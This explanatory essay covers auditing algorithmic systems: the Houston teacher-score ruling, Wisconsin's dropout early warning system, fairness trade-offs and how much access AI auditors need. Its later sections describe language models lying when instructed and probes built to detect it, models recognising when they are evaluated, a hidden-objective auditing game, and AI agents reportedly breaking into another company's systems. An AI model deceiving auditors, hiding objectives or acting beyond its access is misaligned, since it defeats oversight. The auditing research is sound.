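Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith's *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, 2017) reports that SAS treated its algorithms and software as trade secrets and withheld them even from the school district. The district did not verify the scores or hire anyone to do so. Teachers received a general explanation of the method and a list of the students linked to them, but the district admitted that no one could recalculate a score from this information.

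The judge wrote that the teachers' expert had "far greater access to the underlying computer codes" than a teacher would have, but still could not reproduce the scores. He cited a report by Jesse Rothstein, an economist at the University of California and one of the teachers' two expert witnesses. The judge did not specify which code the expert saw, and elsewhere he stated that SAS's source code was unavailable to the teachers. The expert probably saw some of the code but not enough to run the calculation. The expert testified that a proper check would require the equations, source code, decision rules and assumptions, and the district did not rebut this.

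Each teacher's score depends on the scores of other teachers' students, so checking one score requires the data behind all of them as well as the code. The district told teachers that it could not correct a single score without paying SAS to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which might change everyone else's results. The judge found this "house-of-cards fragility" more worrying than the cost.

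The judge relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests. The laboratory had destroyed their urine samples, and an appeals court ruled that they should have been able to test the samples themselves. He reasoned that teachers likewise needed a way to check their scores. The district objected that due process could not force SAS to give up its trade secrets, and the judge agreed. But if a public employer makes employment decisions with a secret algorithm that teachers cannot challenge, he wrote, the proper remedy is "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact".

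This solution is elegant because it puts the pressure on the institution that deploys the model. SAS could keep its code secret, but the district might then be unable to use the scores to dismiss anyone. If customers can't use a vendor's product, the vendor has a reason to reconsider what it shows them.

The teachers lost their other three claims, which were that the scores had no rational connection with good teaching, that the system was too vague, and that it treated teachers unequally. The judge said that the constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools". One of the teachers' experts had conceded that EVAAS scores correlate with effectiveness, if effectiveness means a teacher's effect on test results. So the teachers had a plausible right to check whether SAS had calculated their scores correctly, but no right to a better model.

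The ruling was also preliminary. The judge only refused to dismiss the due process claim before trial, and he did not find that any particular score was wrong. *Audrey Amrein-Beardsley Reviews the Court Decision Slamming VAM* (Ravitch, 2017) nevertheless describes the ruling as blocking the use of value-added scores in Houston. The district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016, though it was still considering EVAAS.

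The argument would be harder to make for a student whom Navigate labels high risk. The teachers had a legally protected interest in their jobs, and the judge found that they could realistically lose them because of their scores. An adviser's suggestion to change majors doesn't take away anything the law clearly protects, and the student can ignore it. The argument would be harder still to make against private colleges and lenders, because the constitutional guarantee binds only public bodies.

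### Why colleges seldom audit their vendors

A college can demand access before it signs a contract, which puts it in a better position than a journalist or a teacher. *Trust, Because You Can't Verify* (Kelso, Soneji et al., 2024) investigates why this advantage rarely gives colleges much control. It draws on interviews with 13 people in senior technology roles at seven US universities, held between August 2023 and April 2024. The sample is small, and the interviews covered privacy and security rather than the accuracy or fairness of models. But a college that can't find out where a vendor sends its students' data is unlikely to find it easier to examine the vendor's predictions.

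Universities do most of their checking before a purchase. They commonly ask the vendor to complete a standard questionnaire of about 300 questions on security and risk. One interviewee saw limited value in this, because if vendors lie, "you have no way to detect" it. For riskier products, some universities also ask for a report from an independent security auditor. Education vendors are therefore used to one kind of third-party audit, but it covers data protection, not whether their models treat students fairly.

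Once a university has signed a contract, it usually has to wait three to five years, until renewal, to question the vendor again. "We don't have an audit process after the fact," one interviewee said. In the meantime, the vendor may change its subcontractors without telling anyone. The gap would matter even more for a predictive model, because the vendor could retrain it several times before the university could ask about it.

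A university may use hundreds or even thousands of products, and an interviewee said that the security team also had too few people to check every statement from every vendor. Some purchases never reach that team, because individual departments buy cheap online software themselves. To examine a student-risk model, a security team would need both time and different skills, such as comparing error rates across groups.

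Universities also have little bargaining power. They choose products mainly on budget and features, and a large vendor may refuse to fill in the questionnaire. Interviewees said they got further when universities acted together, but vendors try to prevent this, and some contracts forbid a university to share the terms it has negotiated. A college that persuaded a vendor to report error rates by race might not be allowed to tell other colleges.

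The most effective leverage Kelso and colleagues found came from the law. One university asked vendors five questions that its state required, on security, accessibility and other matters, and refused to buy from any vendor that did not answer yes to all of them. A state could add a question about whether the vendor has tested its predictions by race. The main federal laws the interviewees relied on protect the privacy of education and health records, so they do little to help a college ask how well a model predicts.

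Still, a college can run the most useful test without EAB's permission. It already has the old risk scores, its students' race as recorded at enrolment, and the names of those who left, so it can count how many Black and white students with the same rating dropped out. A bank can likewise compare a licensed model's predictions with its borrowers' repayments. Any university could have run the query for the totals by race that Feathers requested. Palmer said that if the universities had looked into such disparities before signing multi-year contracts with EAB, "they wouldn't have been caught unawares".

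## What does fuller access to student records and models reveal?

Wisconsin's early warning system flags students who may not finish high school. The state built the predictive model itself, so researchers did not need a vendor's permission to study it. The state's Department of Public Instruction (DPI) gave Perdomo, Britton and colleagues nearly a decade of data and models for *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023). They could check whether flagged students later graduated and whether the flag had made any difference. The Markup could check neither with the totals it obtained for EAB's Navigate.

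### How the Wisconsin system works

In 2011 the department asked for $20 million in grants for struggling school districts. The governor cut school funding instead, and in 2012 the department began piloting the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS), which was much cheaper than the grants would have been.

Each year the department trained a new model for each grade, using the five most recent groups of students whose graduation results it had. The models combined several decision-tree methods. They used more than 40 facts about each student and school, including test scores, attendance, suspensions, race, gender, family income and the size of the student's year group.

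The model estimated each student's chance of graduating on time as a score between 0 and 1. The system added a margin of error, usually about 0.03, on either side of the score and compared that range with a cutoff of 0.785. Students were labelled high risk if the whole range was below the cutoff, low risk if it was all above, and moderate if it straddled the cutoff. With a margin of 0.03, a score of 0.74 was high risk, 0.78 was moderate and 0.83 was low risk. About 11 percent of students were high risk and 6 percent moderate. Counsellors mainly used the labels to decide which new ninth-graders to look at first, which the department recommended but did not require.

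### Good rankings and false alarms

Perdomo and colleagues followed about 215,000 eighth-graders. Nearly 97 percent of the low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83 percent of the moderate-risk students and fewer than 70 percent of the high-risk students. Given one student who graduated on time and one who did not, the model ranked the pair correctly about 80 percent of the time. The scores generally underestimated students' chances of graduating on time, but students with higher scores were still more likely to do so. If a school uses the scores only to decide which students to see first, correct ranking matters more than accurate probabilities.

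The Markup's 2023 investigation made the same system sound much worse. According to The Markup's summary, DEWS was wrong nearly three-quarters of the time when it predicted that a student would not graduate on time. The Markup had examined unpublished research by the department, and its reporter, Feathers, had requested district totals for each label by race from 2012 to 2021 (*DEWS and CCREWS district data*).

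The two results are compatible. Suppose a district has 1,000 students, of whom 100 will not graduate on time, and the model flags 110:

| | Will not graduate on time | Will graduate on time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 33 | 77 | 110 |
| Not flagged | 67 | 823 | 890 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Thirty percent of the students the model flags fail to graduate on time, four times the 7.5 percent rate among the others. A counsellor who picked 110 students at random would find about 11 who needed help, whereas 110 flagged students include 33. The other 70 percent of flags are wrong because most students graduate on time, even in the group with the highest predicted risk.

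As with Navigate, the harm a wrong flag does depends on how the school responds. Middle schools in Racine once used DEWS to choose students for a "Violence Free Zone" programme, which included sending disruptive students to a separate classroom. DEWS flags are usually wrong, so they are a poor basis for choosing those students.

### Why the errors differ by race

The Markup found that DEWS was wrong significantly more often about Black and Hispanic students than about white students. Perdomo and colleagues found, seemingly to the contrary, that the scores were more accurate for non-white students, in the sense that they were closer to the students' true chance of graduating. Among students with an 80 percent graduation rate, white students scored around 0.35 and non-white students around 0.60. A school that helped the lowest-scoring students first would therefore help white students before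 non-white students who were equally at risk.

So the same system could raise more false alarms about Black students and also put them too far down the list. An invented example shows how. It uses graduation rates close to Wisconsin's in 2019–20, which were 75 percent for Black students and just over 94 percent for white students:

| | Black students | White students |
|---|---|---|
| All students | 200 | 160 |
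| Will not graduate on time | 50 | 10 |
| Will graduate on time | 150 | 150 |
| Correct flags | 30 | 6 |
| False alarms | 30 | 6 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 50% | 50% |
| Share of non-graduates flagged | 60% | 60% |
| Share of graduates flagged | 20% | 4% |
| Share of all students flagged | 30% | 7.5% |

The model's flags are equally reliable for both groups, and it identifies the same share of the students who need help in each. But among students who will graduate, Black students are five times as likely to be wrongly flagged.

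To remove that difference, the school could try to cut the false alarms about Black students from 30 to 6. If it still found 30 of the 50 Black students who needed help, its flags would be right 83 percent of the time for Black students and 50 percent of the time for white students. It could instead flag 30 percent of each group, but then it would flag 48 white students, at least 38 of them wrongly, because only 10 will fail to graduate.

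The general reason is a short piece of algebra. Let p be the share of a group that will not graduate, t the share of those students whom the model flags, and v the share of flags that are correct. Correct flags make up pt of the group, so all flags make up pt/v, and false alarms make up the difference. Dividing the false alarms by the share who graduate, 1 − p, gives the false alarm rate:

f = [p / (1 − p)] × t × [(1 − v) / v]

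If two groups have the same t and v but different p, they must have different f. The only exceptions are a model that never raises a false alarm and one that finds nobody. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) traces results of this kind to proofs by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues and by Alexandra Chouldechova.

Access to the model lets the people in charge choose which measure matters most, though it does not remove the conflict. The department could have corrected its scores so that students at equal risk received equal priority, and Perdomo and colleagues recommend fixing such disparities in training. That would have moved non-white students up the list and probably increased the false alarms about them. The extra false alarms seem acceptable if a flag leads to useful help, but probably not if it leads to a separate classroom.

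### What a stand-in model can show

Researchers without access to a vendor's model can build their own. Gándara and her co-authors used data on 15,244 people from a national survey that followed students who were in tenth grade in 2002. The data included 27 common predictors, such as grades, family income and features of the high school. They trained four types of model to predict which students at four-year colleges would earn a bachelor's degree within eight years of their expected high school graduation. The models were right about 77 percent of the time on students whose data was not used in training.

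The errors went in opposite directions for different groups. These are the results for one of the models, a random forest:

| | White | Asian | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earned a degree, but the model predicted failure | 12% | 6% | 19% | 21% |
| Did not earn a degree, but the model predicted success | 65% | 73% | 33% | 28% |

A college that used this model for admissions would reject a larger share of the Black and Hispanic applicants who would have succeeded. If it used the model to offer tutoring, it would overlook about two-thirds of the white students who needed help, but only a third of the Black students who did. The researchers distinguish a statistical disparity from an unjust use of a model, and note that predicting worse outcomes for a group could lead to that group receiving more financial aid.

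The researchers also tested four ways of reducing the disparities, two that changed the training data and two that changed the training process. The most effective required the algorithm to meet a fairness condition during training. It narrowed the gaps for Black and Hispanic students on all four of the study's fairness measures, but no method eliminated them. Giving successful students from disadvantaged groups more weight in the training data hardly helped. Most of the corrections reduced accuracy by only one or two percentage points.

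A stand-in model can show that ordinary student data and standard methods are enough to produce a problem, as they did here with all four types of model. It can't reveal programming mistakes in the vendor's code or the size of the problem in the vendor's product, which may use different predictors and predict whether a student will return next term rather than whether they will earn a degree within eight years. Only whoever trains the model can make the corrections that worked best here, and at most colleges that is the vendor.

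### Correcting scores that a vendor controls

A college that cannot retrain a vendor's model can still change its predictions afterward. McConvey and colleagues tested six ways of doing this on 168,550 records of students entering a public college in Ontario. The college had bought software that selects and trains a model automatically, and its staff could not change the algorithms the software chose.

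The researchers couldn't apply the corrections to the college's own system either, so they trained a replica on its student records and treated the replica as locked. Five corrections used only the replica's scores, the students' demographic groups and, where necessary, their actual outcomes. The sixth also used other facts about the students to train a substitute model. The researchers set up the corrections on one part of the data and tested them on a separate set of 42,138 records.

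In this study, "positive" means that the model predicts success. A false positive is therefore a struggling student who is predicted to succeed and so never appears on an adviser's list. In the Wisconsin examples above, that student would be a missed case, not a false alarm.

Before correction, the replica predicted success for 91.6 percent of international students and 75.6 percent of domestic students. It also missed 56 percent of the international students who later failed, compared with 44 percent of the domestic students who failed.

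| Correction | How it works | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| GetFair | Sets a new cutoff for everyone | Narrowed the gap in predicted success between domestic and international students from 16 points to 12, but missed more struggling domestic students |
| Decoupled classifiers | Adjusts the scores separately for each group | Changed 23 predictions when applied to age, and none for gender or residency |
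| Reject option | Changes borderline predictions according to the student's group | Widened the gap between domestic and international students |
| Modification with bias scores | Flips the predictions it rates as most biased | Nearly equalised how often successful men and women were recognised, but missed far more struggling students of both sexes |
| Bias mitigation | Replaces some predictions with those of a substitute model | Widened the gap between domestic and international students |
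| Group-balanced conformal prediction | Sets a separate cutoff for each group, aiming to predict success for half of it | Brought the groups close together, but flagged about half of all students |

The corrections shifted the disparities without consistently reducing them. One correction, modification with bias scores, is the clearest example of what the researchers call "fairness theatre", in which the figures on a dashboard improve while students are no better off. It made the replica predict success for almost everyone, so the replica recognised almost every successful man and woman, and the gap between the sexes on that measure nearly vanished. But the share of struggling women whom the replica missed rose from 56 to 84 percent, and the share of struggling men from 41 to 73 percent.

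The last correction in the table failed for a more practical reason. At a college with 3,000 new students and 15 advisers, flagging half the students would give each adviser about 100 people to contact in the first weeks of term.

Reject option and bias mitigation widened the gap between domestic and international students because the researchers had programmed both methods to treat the smallest group as disadvantaged. At this college that group was international students, for whom the replica already predicted success more often. Bias mitigation changed 706 predictions, all for international students, and raised their rate of predicted success from 91.6 to 95.6 percent.

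The researchers then labeled the group with the lowest rate of predicted success as disadvantaged. Reject option now narrowed the gap to 8.6 points, but the replica missed 50 percent of struggling domestic students instead of 44 percent. Bias mitigation had no effect because its procedure only worked for a minority.

The researchers blame this failure partly on procurement, which they say leaves colleges unable to detect it. That is not very convincing, because a college that has the scores and knows which students are international could see within minutes that a correction was helping the wrong group. The word "advantaged" is also awkward in an early warning system, because students predicted to succeed get no call from an adviser. After bias mitigation, the replica missed 77 percent of the international students who went on to fail, up from 56 percent, so more of them would have gone without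 that call.

The study covers one college and simulates the limits a vendor would impose. The researchers had no figures from the college's own system to compare with the replica's. They had no data on race, and the college counted students who transferred as unsuccessful. They also had no record of which students had received help, so they could not tell whether the college's early warnings had done any good. They do not expect their exact error rates to apply elsewhere. The finding that a correction can improve one measure by worsening another is more likely to hold in general, since the algebra predicts it wherever groups succeed at different rates.

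### Did the flags help students graduate?

An auditor can measure a model's accuracy by comparing its scores with later outcomes. To measure fairness, the auditor also needs to know which group each student belongs to. To judge whether the model is useful, the auditor also needs to know which flagged students received help, what kind of help they received, and how similar students fared without it.

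Perdomo and colleagues had the scores, labels and cutoff, but no records of the help each student received. A student whose score, with the margin added, was 0.784 was labeled high risk, while a student at 0.786 was labeled moderate risk. Such students were otherwise very similar, so a difference in their graduation rates is probably due to the label. The researchers made this comparison, which economists call a regression discontinuity design, for students within 0.01 of the cutoff in districts that logged in to the system at least once a year.

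| Change of label | Estimated effect on graduating on time | 95% confidence interval | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| From moderate to high risk | +4.8 percentage points | −2.0 to +11.6 | 1,888 |
| From low to moderate risk | +2.2 percentage points | −2.7 to +7.1 | 2,746 |

An improvement of five points would be large, about the difference between a Wisconsin school with a below-average graduation rate and one near the top. But the data are also consistent with no effect or a slightly harmful one. When the researchers included students within 0.02 of the cutoff, the estimate for the high-risk label fell by half, to 2.4 points. The Markup, relying on findings shared before publication, reported that DEWS had no effect on graduation rates for high-risk students. The paper's more cautious conclusion, that the effect is uncertain, is better supported.

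Even a precise estimate would apply only to students near the cutoff. It would not explain the result, because the label might fail if schools ignored it, lacked the money to act on it, or gave help that didn't work. Some evidence supports the first two explanations. Sara Croney, a school superintendent, told The Markup that officials "just handed us the data and said, 'Figure it out.'" About two-thirds of districts logged in to the system at least once a year, which is weak evidence of use, and only 38 percent of the 80 districts that answered The Markup's survey said they used the predictions.

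Randomised trials of other early warning systems have not been much more encouraging. In 2014 the US Department of Education began a trial in 73 schools, about half of which adopted such a system. After a year, the system had reduced the number of chronically absent students but had no effect on suspensions or low grades.

Uncertainty about whether a system is useful can also create a legal problem. García Mathewson explains in *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report* that a US public body that treats people differently by race must have a compelling reason and use race no more than necessary. Preventing dropouts sounds like a compelling reason, but the argument is weaker if the system does not prevent them.

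With the full records, Perdomo and colleagues could also test whether the state needed to score individual students. They trained one model on all the data and another only on school and district data, such as average test scores, spending and local incomes. Among the 11 percent of students each model ranked most at risk, 61 percent of the full model's group graduated on time, compared with 68 percent of the simpler model's group. The simpler model worked almost as well because Wisconsin's schools are highly segregated by race and income, and students at the same school tend to have similar prospects. Five of more than 500 schools accounted for a tenth of the state's dropouts.

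The researchers argue that this small loss of accuracy would not matter. Their test set had about 40,000 students, so each model would select about 4,400. If help raises every selected student's chance of graduating by five percentage points, either list yields about 220 more graduates. But if help enables one in eight of the students who would otherwise not graduate to do so, the lists differ. The full model's list contains about 1,720 such students and would yield about 215 more graduates, while the simpler model's contains about 1,410 and would yield about 176. The case for the simpler model therefore depends on how the help works, and judging that again requires data on what happened after students were flagged. The researchers reply that students on the simpler model's list had better attendance and test scores, so they might respond better to help.

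A system based on schools also requires less personal data, and it can point to remedies, such as smaller classes, that no individual score would suggest. Its main weakness is that it overlooks struggling students at successful schools. The researchers warn against assuming it would work as well in places with a different social geography, such as New York City.

By the time García Mathewson wrote about these findings, Wisconsin DPI was considering changes to its early warning systems. On 12 October 2023, the department stopped providing the predictions and told districts to use their own data while it decided what to do. It gave no reason in its notice.

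## How much access does an audit need?

In Wisconsin, the researchers had the models but no data on the help students received. Yet debates about auditing AI have focused on access to the model, especially on whether someone who can only send queries and read the answers can audit it properly.

### The dispute over black-box access

In January 2024, as far as the public knew, the companies behind the leading language models gave outside auditors little more than the ability to send queries. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* argued that this was too little, mainly because a single harmful answer proves that a model can fail, but queries can't prove that it won't. Nobody can try every input, so even a thousand harmless answers could miss a failure that needs a rare trigger.

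White-box access makes the search more efficient. A model's gradients show how much each small change to the input would raise the probability of a harmful answer, so the auditor can follow them towards a failure instead of guessing. The auditor can also fine-tune the model, or train it a little further. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can almost entirely undo this. Fine-tuning therefore shows what someone who stole or modified the model could do with it.

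A model's internals might even provide evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor suspects that a chatbot panders to its users' politics. Test conversations may reveal pandering, but the auditor learns little if they don't. But if no classifier can predict from the model's internal activations whether the user claimed to be conservative or liberal, the model has little basis for treating the two differently. The paper conceded that such methods were imperfect and that nobody had yet thoroughly analyzed a large model.

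Cen and Alur replied later that year that query access was the minimum, and that whether an auditor needed more depended on the question. They pointed out that a test based on queries still works after the developer changes the model's design, so one standard test can cover many systems and an auditor can repeat it cheaply. Audits under New York City's hiring law compare selection rates by race and sex, and they doubted that this requires more than queries and a realistic set of applicants. They accepted that other questions require more access, such as whether a model retains data that its developer claims to have removed.

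The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because they address different kinds of audit. An auditor needs many representative queries to measure how often something happens, but one trying to rule out a rare failure can send a million queries and still miss it.

### An experiment with access, data and computing power

Cen later tested this with Salil Goyal and Daniel Ho. They varied three resources: how much of the model an auditor can see, how many queries the auditor can make, and how much computing power the auditor has. A small neural network, called a probe, stood in for the auditor, and its size represented the auditor's computing power. For every combination of resources, the researchers trained new probes to answer the audit question from what an auditor with that level of access would receive. They knew the right answers, so they could compare the results across combinations.

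The researchers started with access to the model's final answer, then added the numerical score or word probabilities behind it, and then the hidden layers, which hold the model's intermediate calculations. They added the hidden layer nearest the output first and worked back towards the input.

| | Fairness | Falsified answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit question | How far apart are the model's average predictions for two groups? | Did the developer return the model's real answer? | Is the model's reply a lie? |
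| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 replies per model |
| Size of probe, in parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

For the fairness test, each classifier took five facts about an invented person, including which of two groups the person belonged to, and returned yes or no. Goyal and colleagues trained some classifiers to treat the groups alike and others to treat them differently, so the gap in treatment varied widely. The probe then had to estimate this gap in classifiers it had not been trained on.

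More queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points if the probe was large enough to use them. A larger probe reduced it by 2 to 10 points, and access to the internals by only 1 to 3. This is expected because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's answers, and the answers already contain the necessary information, so an auditor who wants a better estimate mostly needs more answers.

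### Why data can matter more than internals

A standard formula gives the sampling error of a difference between two approval rates. If the auditor has n people from each group, and the groups' approval rates are p₁ and p₂, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

Suppose a lender's model approves 56 percent of white applicants and 48 percent of Black applicants in the auditor's sample, a gap of 8 percentage points.

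| People in each group | Standard error | 95% range for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.0 points | −6 to 22 points |
| 10,000 | 0.7 points | 6.6 to 9.4 points |

With 100 people in each group, the auditor cannot rule out that the model treats the groups equally, or even that it favours Black applicants. Testing a hundred times as many people makes the estimate ten times as precise. The Monitor's standard for Upstart was a gap at least two standard errors from zero. To meet it, the auditor needs about 310 people per group if the gap is 8 points, and about 5,000 if it is 2 points. An auditor with a complete copy of the model would still need these people, because the gap depends on who applies as well as on the formula.

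The company often controls how much data the auditor gets, and Cen and Alur show that its incentive to supply more depends on what the law presumes. If the law presumes that a model is fair until an auditor proves otherwise, a lender with a real gap of 8 points can pass by supplying only 100 records per group. If the law instead presumes that the model is unfair until the lender shows that its gap is below, say, 5 points, a small sample hurts the lender. Even with a measured gap of 1 point, the range of plausible gaps would extend to about 15 points with 100 records per group, but only to 2.4 with 10,000.

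New York City's hiring rules require enough data for a "statistically significant" result but don't specify whether a tool is presumed fair or unfair. If the law presumes fairness, employers have a reason to release as little data as possible. The requirement is also odd because a significance test can reject the claim that a tool is fair, but failing to reject that claim is not a statistically significant finding of fairness.

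### Detecting falsified answers

An auditor who measures approval rates has to trust that the answers come from the model. In the second test, Goyal and colleagues imagined a dishonest developer who receives a query about one person and returns the model's answer for someone else. For example, the auditor might ask about a loan applicant the model would refuse, and the developer might return the model's approval of a similar applicant.

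The researchers made the substitution hard to notice by choosing a substitute who resembled the original person but got the opposite answer, with a score about equally far from the cutoff. When they simply chose the most similar person with the opposite answer, the substitute's score tended to be very close to the cutoff. A probe with access to the scores then detected almost every substitution, so a careless developer is much easier to catch.

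The researchers measured success by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the probe finds a randomly chosen falsified answer more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. (This is the measure behind the ranking of pairs of students in Wisconsin.)

With the model's yes-or-no predictions alone, AUROC stayed at about 0.50 however many queries the auditor made and however large the probe was, because a false "yes" looks exactly like a true one. On average, the score behind the prediction added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the first layer 0.05. The first layer probably helps because it is closest to the input and retains some information about the person that later layers have lost.

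These gains bring the average to about 0.69, which includes auditors with only one query per model. An auditor with more data would do better, although returns diminished after about 100 queries. Data helped only auditors who could see more than the model's prediction. The developer in this test also gave the auditor the model's real internals, but for the wrong person. Goyal and colleagues think that inventing several layers of plausible internals would be harder than changing a "no" to a "yes", but they did not test a developer who tried.

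### Detecting lies by language models

The third test used replies from Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. Each model had to say whether a simple statement was true, and was sometimes instructed to deceive the user. For example, Llama confirmed that Bishkek is a city when told to be truthful, but called it a traditional Kyrgyz dish when told to deceive. The probe received the user's question and the reply, but not the instructions.

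These are average AUROC scores across the four models, using the largest probe:

| What the auditor sees | 100 replies | 3,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the reply | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Plus word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Plus one hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Plus five more hidden layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Across all amounts of data, access to the first hidden layer added about 0.13, and each layer after it added 0.01 or less. An auditor with access to one hidden layer and 100 replies did slightly better than one with 3,000 replies and no hidden layers. Computing power hardly mattered. A probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035, and ordinary logistic regression did about as well as the neural networks.

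The value of access varied by model. With 3,000 replies and a smaller probe, the text alone gave 0.91 for Gemma but only 0.78 for Mistral. An access rule based on tests of Gemma might therefore leave an auditor of Mistral with too little access. Mistral was also the only model for which enough extra data could make up for the missing hidden layers.

Goyal and colleagues then tried the same probes, without retraining, on other kinds of lies. In one set, a user announced a harmful plan and the model denied knowing the answer to a dangerous question. In another, the model changed its usual answer to a multiple-choice question. In the last, it described its character as the opposite of what it normally claimed. With full access and the most data, average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On the multiple-choice lies, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing.

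More training data usually made probes with hidden layers slightly worse at detecting new kinds of lies, and more access also made them worse at detecting some kinds. This is probably because the probes had partly learned to recognise a model that has been told to deceive, rather than a lie. An auditor rarely knows in advance what kind of lie to look for, so 0.67 is a better guide to a real audit than 0.99.

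### How far the results carry

Goyal and colleagues ran every combination of resources 64 times, with different random choices of data and starting values. Much of their fairness analysis relies on contour plots that show each combination's best result on the test data. A real auditor gets one attempt, so cannot pick the best of many. The lie-detection averages above avoid this problem. For the text of Mistral's replies, the best run scored 0.81 and the average run 0.78, which suggests the size of the problem.

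The small classifiers are a more serious limitation. They had three hidden layers and five inputs, far fewer than Upstart's model has, and the researchers trained them on invented data. The fairness result should still hold for larger models because it follows largely from the arithmetic of sampling. There is less reason to expect the first hidden layer of a commercial model to be as useful for catching falsified answers. The probes also give only a lower limit on what this access can reveal, since another method might find more.

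The experiment did not test access to the model's training data or the ability to retrain the model. No number of queries would replace these in a search for a less discriminatory alternative.

In a 2025 game, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested access on a more open-ended task by having teams search a language model for a hidden objective. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the team that could only query the model did not. This supports the 2024 case for deeper access, since the auditors did not know what they were looking for. But the successful team had both weights and training data, so the result does not show which of them mattered, and the teams may also have differed in skill. Goyal and colleagues also cite research in which deception detectors with white-box access performed only slightly better than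 those without it.

Some policy proposals set access by the level of risk. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), the European Union's Code of Practice, which AI developers can sign, probably requires query access before release. This would include access to versions of the model with the fewest safeguards and to the reasoning the model writes out before it answers. Under the proposal, this minimum may be enough for minor updates and for new models that pose little systemic risk. Higher risk is a good reason to demand a more thorough audit, but it does not determine what the auditor needs. An auditor of a high-risk hiring model may learn more from data on 10,000 applicants than from access to all of the model's hidden layers.

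### Is the audited model the one in use?

An auditor with a copy of the model could expose the falsified answers in Goyal and colleagues' experiment by rerunning the same queries. But the copy has to be the same model that customers use. If a developer gave the auditor a well-behaved model and served customers a different one, the audit report could be entirely accurate without making those customers any safer.

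The two models can also differ without dishonesty, as when Upstart updated its model during the monitorship. A language model's behaviour depends on the developer's instructions and filters, so the same weights may produce different answers in a test and in a product. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state the conditions under which they are valid and lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold.

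Cen and Alur see an advantage in queries because auditors can definitively attribute the answers to the system they are testing. That is true if the auditor queries the live product. If the developer sets up a separate connection for the audit, somebody still has to show that it reaches the same system as the live product. Cen and Alur leave open how to guarantee that an audit's evidence reflects the system in use.

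An auditor could check whether the model supplied for the audit matches the live product by sending the same queries to both, using an ordinary customer's account for the live product. If the two models disagreed about 1 percent of loan applications, the chance that 300 randomly chosen applications would all get matching answers would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. So 300 matches are good evidence that the models disagree about less than 1 percent of applications, but the test could easily miss a change that affects only a rare type of applicant. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the auditor would have to compare patterns across many replies.

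A cryptographic fingerprint is more exact. It is a short code calculated from the file that contains the model's weights, and changing a single weight changes the code. The auditor can record the fingerprint of the audited model and later compare it with the fingerprint of the model on the company's servers. But a company could calculate the second fingerprint from the audited file while serving its customers from another. Some processors can sign a record of the software they have loaded, so the auditor can rely less on the company's word. The auditor then has to trust the processor's maker and still confirm that all the customers' queries go to those machines.

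Even perfectly matching weights would not guarantee the same behaviour. Goyal and colleagues cite 2025 research that found language models can often tell when someone is evaluating them.

### Giving access without giving away secrets

An auditor can study a model's internals without receiving a copy of the model if the auditor's programs run on the developer's servers and return only the results. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* calls this "de facto white-box" access. Part of this access was already available commercially in 2024, when OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 without seeing its weights.

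The results can themselves reveal secrets. Suppose that part of a model multiplies two inputs by secret weights, a and b, and adds the products. An auditor who can see the inputs and the sum can work out both weights from two queries. If inputs of 2 and 1 give 7, and inputs of 1 and 1 give 4, then a is 3 and b is 1. Real models have far more weights, but an interface that returned enough of these intermediate values could still let an auditor reconstruct parts of the model. A developer may therefore have good reason to refuse some requests, and the paper suggests a procedure for settling such disputes. It also acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to design an interface that is both flexible and secure enough.

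Another option is to let the auditor develop tests freely on a mock model and mock data, then have those tests run on the real system. The Monitor's work with a copy of Upstart's model suggests that this is practical for lending, but the auditor still depends on whoever runs the final tests.

Auditors can also work in a secure room on the developer's premises, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors do at nuclear sites. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) proposes "clean rooms" whose computers have no outside network connection and no way to export data. Only technical specialists would use these rooms, to examine weights, test results and security incidents. Generalist auditors would read policies and financial records on the company's ordinary systems.

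The paper has not tested this plan, but on-site work has begun in a simpler form. In 2026, three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, though the investigators could not query the main model involved. A secure room protects the company's secrets, but auditors working in one still can't be sure they have access to everything relevant.

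Contracts and professional rules can add protection, as they do in financial auditing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* says that a developer's employees may be a greater risk than its auditors, because rival companies regularly try to hire them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI system could analyse or summarise material too sensitive for any auditor to read. The auditor would then need a way to know that the summary left out nothing important.

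Cryptographic proofs may offer the strongest protection. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it. The lender would first publish a fingerprint of its model, then run the model on an agreed set of applicants and produce a proof that the model with that fingerprint gave the reported approval rates. The auditor could verify the proof without seeing the weights. Research on such audits dates back to at least 2023 and includes *Trustless Audits Without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024).

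Such a proof does not show that the applicants were representative, or that the same model handles customers' applications. It also works only for a calculation that both sides can specify in advance, such as an approval rate, so it is of little help in searching for a hidden objective. Producing the proof takes far more computing power than running the model, which is a serious obstacle for the largest models.

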